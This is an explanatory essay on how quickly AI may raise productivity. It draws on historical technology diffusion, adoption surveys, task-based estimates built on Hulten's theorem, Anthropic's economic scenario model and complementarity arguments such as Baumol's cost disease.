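The main historical evidence comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They passed half in about 1920, nearly four decades after the stations opened.

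In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand near a shaft, often on several floors, and the shafts kept turning even when most machines were idle. Many owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. Firms also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

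Once factories had changed, the gains came quickly. TFP growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motors. So the history supports a long delay followed by rapid gains better than it supports gradual gains throughout.

Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 1974 and 1994, then by about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004. Part of the increase came from the computer industry itself, and part from businesses such as retail chains that had reorganised their stock and deliveries around computers. Growth then averaged about 1.3% a year over the next decade.

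Two cases could be unusual, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, and the average lag for the internet was under ten years. The lag measures only when a technology arrives in a country, so a country with a few hundred computers counts as having adopted them even if most of its firms still use paper.

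### Why early gains can stay hidden

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give another reason for the delay. To use a new technology well, firms must redesign work and train people. Statisticians count the wages firms pay for this as a cost, but mostly do not count what the firms gain from it as an investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and later rise steeply, in the shape of a J.

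A hypothetical bakery with ten workers sells $400,000 of bread a year. One worker then spends a year reorganising the work around new software, and sales fall to $360,000. Measured productivity drops by 10%, which understates the bakery's performance because it has also produced a better way of working that might be worth $40,000. The next year all ten workers bake again and sales reach $440,000. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the improvement because the bakery is only 10% more productive than when it started.

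Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that by the end of 2017, American TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they allowed for hidden investment in computer hardware and software. But people can also use the J-curve to excuse a disappointing technology, since productivity growth would be weak both before a boom and if the technology failed to deliver one. Anyone who claims that AI's gains are hidden should be able to point to the hidden investment, for example in the hours that staff spend on training and redesign.

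### Why AI might spread faster

Amodei accepts that diffusion takes time. According to Fortune (2026), this is why he forecasts the loss of only half of entry-level office jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that the delay only gives people more time, and that it may be shorter than they expect.

One reason is that AI runs on equipment people already own. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) contrasts this with electricity, which reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities. The report calculates that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. These comparisons are good evidence about first use but weaker evidence about reorganisation, since electric motors also did little for factories that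 bought them without reorganising.

Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI might also help organisations adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument, taken partly from Aschenbrenner, that a highly capable system could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. An AI that learned like a good new employee would overcome much of the difficulty with unwritten knowledge, but as Patel argues, models have so far lacked basic learning abilities. Organisations would also have to allow this. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites the sociologist Everett Rogers's finding that most failures happen after the decision to adopt, while the organisation is implementing the technology. An AI can draft a new procedure for approving loans in minutes, but the bank's managers still have to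 agree on who is responsible for a bad loan.

The trading firm Citadel Securities argues that a technology isn't adopted faster just because it can improve itself. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses that argument. Its title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described how new firms destroy old ones. Amodei relies on the same process when he expects start-ups to help traditional companies adopt AI or, if that fails, to take their customers.

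This is his best reply, because a new firm has no old routines to change. David's history partly supports it. Growing industries electrified first because they were building new factories anyway, but electrification as a whole still took decades. Start-ups should displace slow firms sooner in advertising or software, where a few people with computers can serve many customers, than in banking or electricity supply, where a newcomer needs licences and a lot of capital.

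### What the adoption figures measure

The main official source of US data on AI adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks about their recent use of AI. Its results are very different from those of surveys of individuals.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in at least one business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
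| The same, weighting each firm by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| People using generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
| People using generative AI at work or in private life | May 2026 | 62% |
| Share of all work hours in which people use generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% |

The first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the census data. They differ because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if one firm has 910 employees, nine firms have 10 each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI, but the figure weighted by employment is 91%. The weighted figure is the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI. The share who use AI themselves could be lower, since the large firm might use it only in its sales office.

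*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports 41% for use at work, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62% for any use. Workers can try a chatbot without their firm adopting anything, which helps explain why these numbers are higher than those for firms. The Stanford researchers add that people may overlook AI inside familiar tools such as spell checkers, so self-reports may miss some use.

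AI use among firms has grown steadily in 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20–23% expected to use it within six months. Such expectations have recently been accurate. In a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026. Firms had been too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14%. Firms therefore do not foresee a sudden jump, though their forecasts cover only six months.

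AI use also varies widely by firm size and industry. In August 2026, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share had already reached 50–60% around the start of the year.

Adoption continues after first use, however. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes three stages: applying AI in at least one function, building it into recurring processes, and having AI agents help to prepare, carry out or check the work under human supervision. Most firms are probably still at the start of this sequence. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions. Similarly, the September 2025 guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, less than 1% of its users used one on any given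 day.

The evidence on depth is the oldest in the table. AI agents could not do a day's work in August 2024, so the share of work hours is probably higher now. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, which shows how far adoption can go. But these companies have unusual expertise and a strong interest in using their own product, so a typical insurance company is unlikely to match them soon.

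### Law and politics as a brake

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that regulation often prohibits productive uses of today's AI outright, in many cases for good reasons, and that governments will have to change the rules. Old institutions can also block modernisation without any prohibition. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of the delays.

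Rules for AI developers probably matter less for growth than rules about who may do a task. In May 2026, a post on Narayanan and Kapoor's website discussed a rumoured White House order under which companies would voluntarily have new models evaluated before release. Such an evaluation might delay a model by weeks or months, whereas a rule that only a qualified person may sign a legal document or approve a treatment can keep every model out of that task for years, however capable the model is.

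Political opposition can slow AI too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points to movements for a pause or moratorium on advanced AI, which could delay its effects whatever the technology can do. Narayanan warned in July that the existing backlash would grow if professions simply accepted that AI will do much of their work. The sudden, widespread job losses forecast in the fast view would anger many voters and give them a reason to resist. Amodei's faster timetable is therefore hard to reconcile with the assumption that politics stays as it is.

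Law can speed up a technology's spread as well as slow it. In 2000 the United States gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones, which removed an obstacle to doing business online. A similar law could establish who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake, and cautious firms might then adopt agents sooner.

### How an adoption estimate goes wrong

AI's effect on labour productivity can be estimated by multiplying the share of work hours in which people use it by the gain in those hours. In the August 2024 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI. A common mistake is to count everyone who has used AI as someone whose work has changed. Multiplying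 the 25% by the 40% of adults in this way would give a gain of 10%, which is at least eleven times too high.

Changing a survey question can also make adoption appear to grow faster than it did. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, around 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June. By the end of the year the figure was 18%. But in November the Census Bureau had stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking about "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounts. Adoption was already rising quickly on the old question, by 68% in the year to September, but Poleg warns that not all of the increase between the old and new questions is growth.

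People who expect slow change can go wrong by applying past adoption lags to AI unchanged. Adding Comin and Hobijn's average lag of 45 years to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2067, but adding the internet's lag gives a date before 2032. Neither date is a forecast of when AI will transform work, because both lags end when a technology first arrives in a country.

How much of an earlier technology's delay will recur with AI depends on what caused the delay and whether those causes still apply. Suppose, for illustration, that electrification took 40 years because power lines took 15, old factory buildings took another 15 to wear out, and managers needed 10 to learn how to use motors well. An office that adopts AI already has computers and can keep its building, so only the last 10 years would carry over. A car factory that needs new robots might face most of the 40. Firms won't necessarily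 reorganise in two fifths of the time just because people began using AI in two years rather than the internet's five. A worker can open a chatbot alone, but changing how a company approves loans requires the agreement of managers, lawyers and regulators.

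## Estimate the near-term gain from the tasks AI takes over

Most ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are made by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. The same calculation converts today's hours of AI use into a productivity gain, but forecasters have to guess the numbers a decade ahead, and their guesses differ widely. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) found predictions ranging from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year. In 2023, two Goldman Sachs economists predicted about 1.5 points.

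### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose ordering and paperwork make up 10% of a bakery's costs, and new software makes that work 30% cheaper. Total costs fall by 3%, so the same money buys about 3% more bread. Hulten showed that the sum also works for a whole economy:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of spending × fall in the task's cost)

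A forecaster can estimate the near-term gain from the direct savings on the tasks AI takes over, without knowing how the tasks fit together or where the freed workers go. If firms already use people and machines where they are worth most, moving a few of them elsewhere changes total output very little. The estimate therefore works for small changes in an efficient, competitive economy.

Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024 and uses inputs from that time. A few weeks after it circulated, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and estimated a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists both sets of inputs.

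| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that will be worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

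In Acemoglu's case, AI affects 4.6% of the economy (20% × 23%). It saves 27% of the labour cost there, and labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, or what ordinary 2% growth adds in four months.

Exposure affects the estimate more than any other single input, though the other three together matter slightly more. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's 60% raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2.0%. Replacing only the share worth automating gives 1.4%, and replacing only the saving gives 1.0%.

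The 60% is also the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's numbers. Acemoglu's 20% comes from research that rated each task by whether AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. The 60% comes from a study that instead compared AI's abilities with those that jobs require. A surgeon needs memory and reasoning, which AI has, but spends much of the day on things AI cannot do. The study also measured a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are close. So the two sides partly disagree about what "exposed" means, and better information about AI would not settle that.

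The 23% figure is better supported. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that, at the prices of the time, American firms would save money by using AI for 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Computing has been getting cheaper by about 22% a year. At that rate, the cost falls by more than 90% in a decade, and the share of tasks worth automating rises to about 50%. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

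Acemoglu estimated the saving per task by averaging two experiments, in which writers gained 40% and call-centre staff 14%. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers gained 56%, and raised the call-centre figure to 25% because staff kept improving after the first month. Their average is 40%. Their estimates range from 0.07 percentage points a year, using the lowest plausible value for each input, to 1.24, using the highest.

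Their second method compares AI with earlier technologies instead of looking at tasks. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in America during the computer boom after 1995. If AI resembles those technologies, it should add something similar for about a decade, but the fast and slow camps disagree about whether it does. *Miracle or Myth?*, a study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, combines gains per task with likely adoption rates and the links between industries. Its estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year falls between the two task-based estimates.

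### Which 2024 inputs look out of date

The 23% figure is the most outdated. It doesn't account for any fall in the price of AI over ten years, and it is based on a technology that firms often had to adapt to each job separately. A bakery that wants a camera to spot burnt loaves has to pay for a system that does that, but it can use the same language model to answer emails and check invoices.

Exposure is harder to judge. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and finds that both cover tasks worth about 18–20% of all wages. But Acemoglu's figure covers tasks that AI could do in principle, while Anthropic's covers tasks for which people already use it, so the match doesn't confirm his 20%. If use has caught up with what seemed possible in 2023, the share that is possible now must be larger.

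Acemoglu's 27% saving per task has held up better than one might expect, given that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 used much weaker models. A 2025 estimate from conversations with Claude implies that people work about five times as fast on the tasks they bring to it. But people bring a chatbot the tasks it does well, and a conversation does not show how long they later spend checking the answer. Korinek and colleagues rely on field trials instead and start from gains that cut the time per task by 26–36%, which puts Acemoglu's figure near the bottom of their range.

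Combining his 20% exposure with the other side's 50% and 40% gives a gain of 2.1% over the decade, or about 0.2 points a year. That is three times his estimate but less than a third of theirs. A much larger gain would require AI to reach a far larger part of the economy.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

Each of these estimates is a single figure for ten years. The model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 starts from the same theorem, but its inputs change monthly until 2030. It also calculates who earns the gains and what happens to people whose work AI takes over.

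The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers, and AI directly affects only the tasks in these occupations. It affects all other workers, such as electricians and cooks, indirectly. The model treats each instance of a task separately, because a firm might use AI to review some contracts but not others.

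| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of their instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each instance | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

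The first three rows determine the TFP gain. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the logarithmic equivalent of a 57% gain (ln 1.57).

Whether AI replaces a worker or helps one doesn't change this sum, since the saving is the same, but it greatly affects who gets paid. When AI takes over a contract review, the lawyer's whole fee goes to the owners of the software and chips, even if the client saves only a little. New tasks for workers return some of the income to them. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation over the next thirty years, so the modest scenario continues recent history and the extreme one breaks with it.

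Three frictions slow the adjustment. First, office workers who lose their jobs search less effectively outside office work. In normal times, such a search is 17% as effective as one in the worker's own field, which fits official data showing that about one in seven unemployed people who find work change occupational groups. The substantial and extreme scenarios lower this figure to 8% and 4%, partly because so many people would be looking at once. Second, growing occupations advertise only part of the jobs they need each month. Third, wages in cognitive work fall slowly, taking a year to close half the gap to the level that would employ everyone.

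The results for the start of 2030 are as follows. The "no-AI path" is an economy that grows at 2% a year.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
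| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth over four years. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7%), but the average wage is only 2% higher than it would otherwise be. The MIT Stone Center converts the scenarios into average TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year since 2024. The substantial scenario, at 0.51, is therefore a little below Aghion and Bunel's central estimate, although most of its gain comes at the end of the period.

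In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive the entire increase in output. Electricians and nursing aides do well because their labour becomes scarce. Office workers lose income, and making up the loss would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP each year, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare together. The economy could afford this because its gain is almost three times their loss. Anthropic's Jack Clark makes this point in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), advising policymakers to "get ready to spend".

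The size of the gain doesn't show how much workers lose, however. If AI has the abilities and adoption of the substantial scenario but the displacement of the extreme scenario, and new capital is slow to arrive, GDP rises by 7.2%, but compensating office workers would take 84% of that gain. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this kind of technology "so-so" because it is good enough to replace people but not to make anyone much richer.

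The unemployment figures are less certain than they look because they depend on how quickly pay falls. In the extreme scenario, if wages for cognitive work adjusted at once, they would end up 42% below the no-AI path, and unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6%. If wages hardly adjusted, they would rise slightly and unemployment would reach 24%. The model estimates these workers' total loss fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much of that loss would come from lower pay and how much from lost jobs.

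### Where the 15% comes from

No single input could produce 15% growth. In the simple formula, the substantial scenario gives a TFP gain of 3.2%. Raising one input to its extreme value increases that gain to 5.4% for the share of tasks affected, 4.9% for diffusion, or 5.8% for the gain per task. Raising all three increases it to 14.4%, because the formula multiplies them.

AI performs about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026 by these measures, and 30% at the start of 2030. The share follows an S-shaped curve that is steep by the end of this period. With the slopes the paper specifies, it rises from about 17% to 30% during 2029, so firms would hand AI roughly an eighth of all the work in the United States in that year.

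In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4% higher by then than it would be without AI, and GDP is 32% higher. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, because each automated task needs a machine to do it. The capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI, and by a rough calculation this adds about 1.7 times as much to output as the TFP gain does. If investors were slower to supply capital, the GDP gain would shrink to 21%, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI rather than 10% higher. If capital were available without limit at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher.

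Diffusion is the hardest of the extreme inputs to believe. Going from 10% to 60% of instances in three and a half years would require law firms, hospitals and insurers to reorganise far faster than they did for any earlier technology. The other inputs are easier to believe, because the gain per task is only half the estimate from Claude conversations on a log scale, and AI agents already do much of the work of programmers.

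Growth of 15% would also be hard to sustain. Cognitive occupations account for only 62% of the work, so AI's share could double at most once more after 2030. After that, growth would have to come from better performance on the same tasks, from robots or from faster discovery.

### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents said when they expected AI to match a professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also said how widely workers would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The model then used these answers to project the economy, so respondents didn't have to forecast GDP themselves.

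At the median, people expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which is close to the extreme scenario, but to do only 40% of the work it could do. They expected it to cut the time for a suitable task by a third, and a displaced worker to search for a job for about eight months instead of the usual three. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path, growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 4.6%. Anthropic rounds the GDP figure up to 10% on its web page for the model.

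Respondents disagreed widely, which the median does not show. Roughly three in ten thought AI would not speed up even the tasks it suits best, while about half thought it would cut the time those tasks take by at least half. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3% to 19%.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Based on the survey's eight tasks, the median cognitive worker thought AI would be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group said 27%. Using 27% in the simple formula, with the public's other median answers, reduces the TFP gain from 4.6% to 1.8%. People may underrate the threat to their own jobs, but they also know those jobs far better than they know contract law or bookkeeping. The survey is reasonable evidence that Americans expect a noticeable effect, but weak evidence for the 8.6% figure.

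### How far to trust the model

Anthropic's institute published the model, and the company gains if people believe that AI will soon do half of all office work. The equations give little cause for suspicion because they are mostly standard, anyone can change the inputs online, and Acemoglu and other economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The company's interest matters more for the choice of scenarios and for which one its executives quote. The starting figure for tasks affected also comes from people's use of Claude, which may not resemble their use of other AI.

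Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out advanced robots, recessions, financial crises and catastrophes. It also leaves out any slump in demand. If a fifth of office workers lost their jobs, they would spend less, and shops and restaurants might then lay off staff too.

The model's assumptions nearly guarantee that AI has a small effect on research. They set research spending as a share of GDP, and that share follows the same path with or without AI. A 5% gain in GDP therefore raises the research budget by 5% and speeds up the growth of ideas from, for example, 1.00% to 1.05% a year. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger in 2030 than without AI. More than one reviewer thought this too low. Other reviewers called the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and some felt that the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data.

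The three scenarios differ little through 2027. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### Where the formula breaks down

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, so it can overstate the gain from a transformation. Suppose tasks that make up a fifth of spending become 100 times cheaper. The logarithmic form of the formula then gives output 2.5 times its old level. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues assume, output rises by only about 50%, because the other four fifths of the work has not become cheaper. The error grows as AI improves, but it is small for the changes expected by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the MIT Stone Center gets 14.4%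 from the simple formula and 13.4% from the full model.

New products are a more serious omission, because the formula only adds up savings on things that people already buy. A forecaster using it in 1995 would have counted cheaper letters and catalogues as benefits of the internet but left out search engines. A drug that cures an untreatable disease adds nothing to the estimate because it has no share of today's spending. Aghion and Bunel's historical method partly avoids this problem, since growth in the 1920s included the new goods that electricity made possible. The economist Jonathan Haskel instead treats AI as an innovation that firms build through investment in software, data and other intangible assets. According to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he expects up to 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States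 and about 0.3 in Europe.

The hardest problem for the 2024 estimates is that AI keeps improving. Using fixed inputs means assuming that the AI of 2034 will do roughly what the AI of 2024 did. If exposure, the share worth automating and the saving per task each grew by 10% a year from Acemoglu's starting values, they would reach 52%, 60% and 70% after ten years, and the gain would be 11.6% rather than 0.66%. None of those three levels is absurd. Korinek and colleagues do let their inputs rise, but they choose the path in advance, so they can account for AI helping to build better AI only by choosing higher inputs at the start. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement.

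This also limits how much the low estimates count against Amodei's century in a decade. In the version of the formula used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, neither the share of work nor the saving can exceed 100%, so the formula can at most double productivity. A century of ordinary growth multiplies income by 7.2, so anyone who uses the formula rules out the fast view before looking at any evidence about AI. The formula is still a good guide to what firms can save in the next few years by doing their existing work more cheaply.

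## Find the work that still limits output

Adding up the savings from each task is a good way to estimate AI's economic gains while AI does a small part of the economy's work. Once it does most of the work, the gain depends on how much the tasks depend on one another. Tasks are complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. A bakery with infinitely fast mixers can still sell only as much bread as it can bake, so baking is its weak link. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

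Jones points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet are not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion in an instant.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth expand. The TFP of American farming, for example, rose about tenfold between 1950 and 2021, while that of private business as a whole a little more than doubled. But people did not want ten times as much food, so food became cheap, workers left farming, and its share of GDP fell towards zero.

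A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1950, but a barber's pay has had to keep up with what other jobs offer, so haircuts have become more expensive relative to food. Economists call this rise in the relative price of work whose productivity grows slowly Baumol's cost disease.

AI's effect on growth depends partly on the share of spending that goes to the industries it improves. Suppose half of spending goes on things whose productivity grows by 10% a year and half on things that never improve. The economy grows by 5%. If the fast half's share later falls to a tenth of spending, growth falls to 1%, even though productivity in those industries still grows by 10% a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may come to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Automating new tasks can offset this, and in their model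 the two effects can balance, so that growth stays steady while machines take over nearly all tasks.

### A worked case

Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks, all done by people. AI then makes a share f of the tasks free and unlimited, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Output grows by a factor of

(1 − f)^(1/(s − 1))

where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If f and s are both 0.5, the factor is 0.5^(−2), or 4. Half of the work has become free, and output is four times as high.

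The fourfold gain consists of two doublings. Output doubles once because twice as many people now do each remaining task. It doubles again because firms can substitute the free tasks for some of the scarce work. For example, a builder with unlimited free planning wastes fewer hours on site. If firms had to combine tasks in fixed proportions (s = 0), only the first doubling would happen.

| Elasticity s | Output when half the tasks are free | Growth per year if this takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 30 years | Output when 90% are free |
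|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 7.2% | 2.3% | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 10.4% | 3.4% | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 14.9% | 4.7% | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 10 times | 26% | 8.0% | about 2,150 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 100% | 26% | 10 billion times |

As s approaches 1, the gain grows without limit even if AI takes over only a few tasks. The last row is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how much an optimist can raise the predicted gain by assuming a slightly higher elasticity.

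Extending AI to new tasks raises output far more than making it better at tasks it already does. If s is 0.5 and half the tasks become ten times cheaper, output rises to 2.3 times its original level. If they become a hundred times cheaper, it rises to 3.3 times, and if they become free, to 4 times. Making 90% of tasks free instead of half multiplies output by another 25, to 100 times its original level.

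By the same formula, to match a century of ordinary growth, a factor of 7.2, AI would have to do about 63% of all work at no cost if s is 0.5, or 75% if s is 0.3. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, so complementarity alone does not rule out the fast view. But the formula assumes that every displaced lawyer and programmer becomes as useful as an experienced nurse or electrician and has the equipment to do the job, which would be extraordinary within ten years.

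Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, do a similar calculation in which neither workers nor machines move. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If it became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

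Conversable Economist quotes a similar result from Jones's journal article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. Those figures imply an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same replacement would double GDP.

These gains are small largely because the calculation assumes that displaced workers don't move to other work. If cognitive work is a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3, the gain is 19%, but it would be 48% if displaced workers doubled the labour available for the other human tasks. If investors also doubled the stock of machines, output would be 2.4 times its old level. Jones and Tonetti's figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the first year or two after such a shock, but a poor guide to the second decade.

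### What Jones and Tonetti found about the past

The two economists assume a fixed list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Firms use whichever is cheaper, so a task passes to machines when the two costs are equal. At that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly does not. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950. This gives an equation for productivity growth:

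TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline combines people's own improvement with anything that raises productivity on every task at once. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) breaks down roughly as 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, where −0.1% is the baseline. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and this gap accounts for essentially all TFP growth.

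To measure the contribution of automation, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. In a weak-link economy, improving machines only on the tasks they already did in 1950 would soon have added almost nothing. The loss is smaller in other cases, at 28% for farming since 1950 and about half for retail and software since 1987.

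The weak point is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each task machines did in each decade. By this count, people did 67% of private-sector tasks in 1950 and only 19% in 2023. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula implies that concentrating labour on a much smaller share of tasks made it about six times as productive, a gain of roughly 2.5% a year. That slightly exceeds the 2.3% growth they measure in the productivity of labour, so their baseline is just below zero.

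So the historical result rests on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti open their January 2026 draft with a disclaimer that the use of ChatGPT is the key "weak link" in the results and that the numbers could change. In the March version they drop the disclaimer but call the measurement "heroic". They also test what happens if machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate. The minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. ChatGPT may well have overestimated the rate, because the list includes only tasks that existed in 1950. Newer work, such as repairing computers, is not listed as a separate task.

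The share of growth lost by freezing automation also depends on the elasticity, rising from 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A loss of more than 100% means that productivity would have fallen for 70 years while machines improved, which is hard to believe. Either the elasticity is below 0.5 or the automation rate used in the calculation is too high.

### What they project

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They consider one case in which AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

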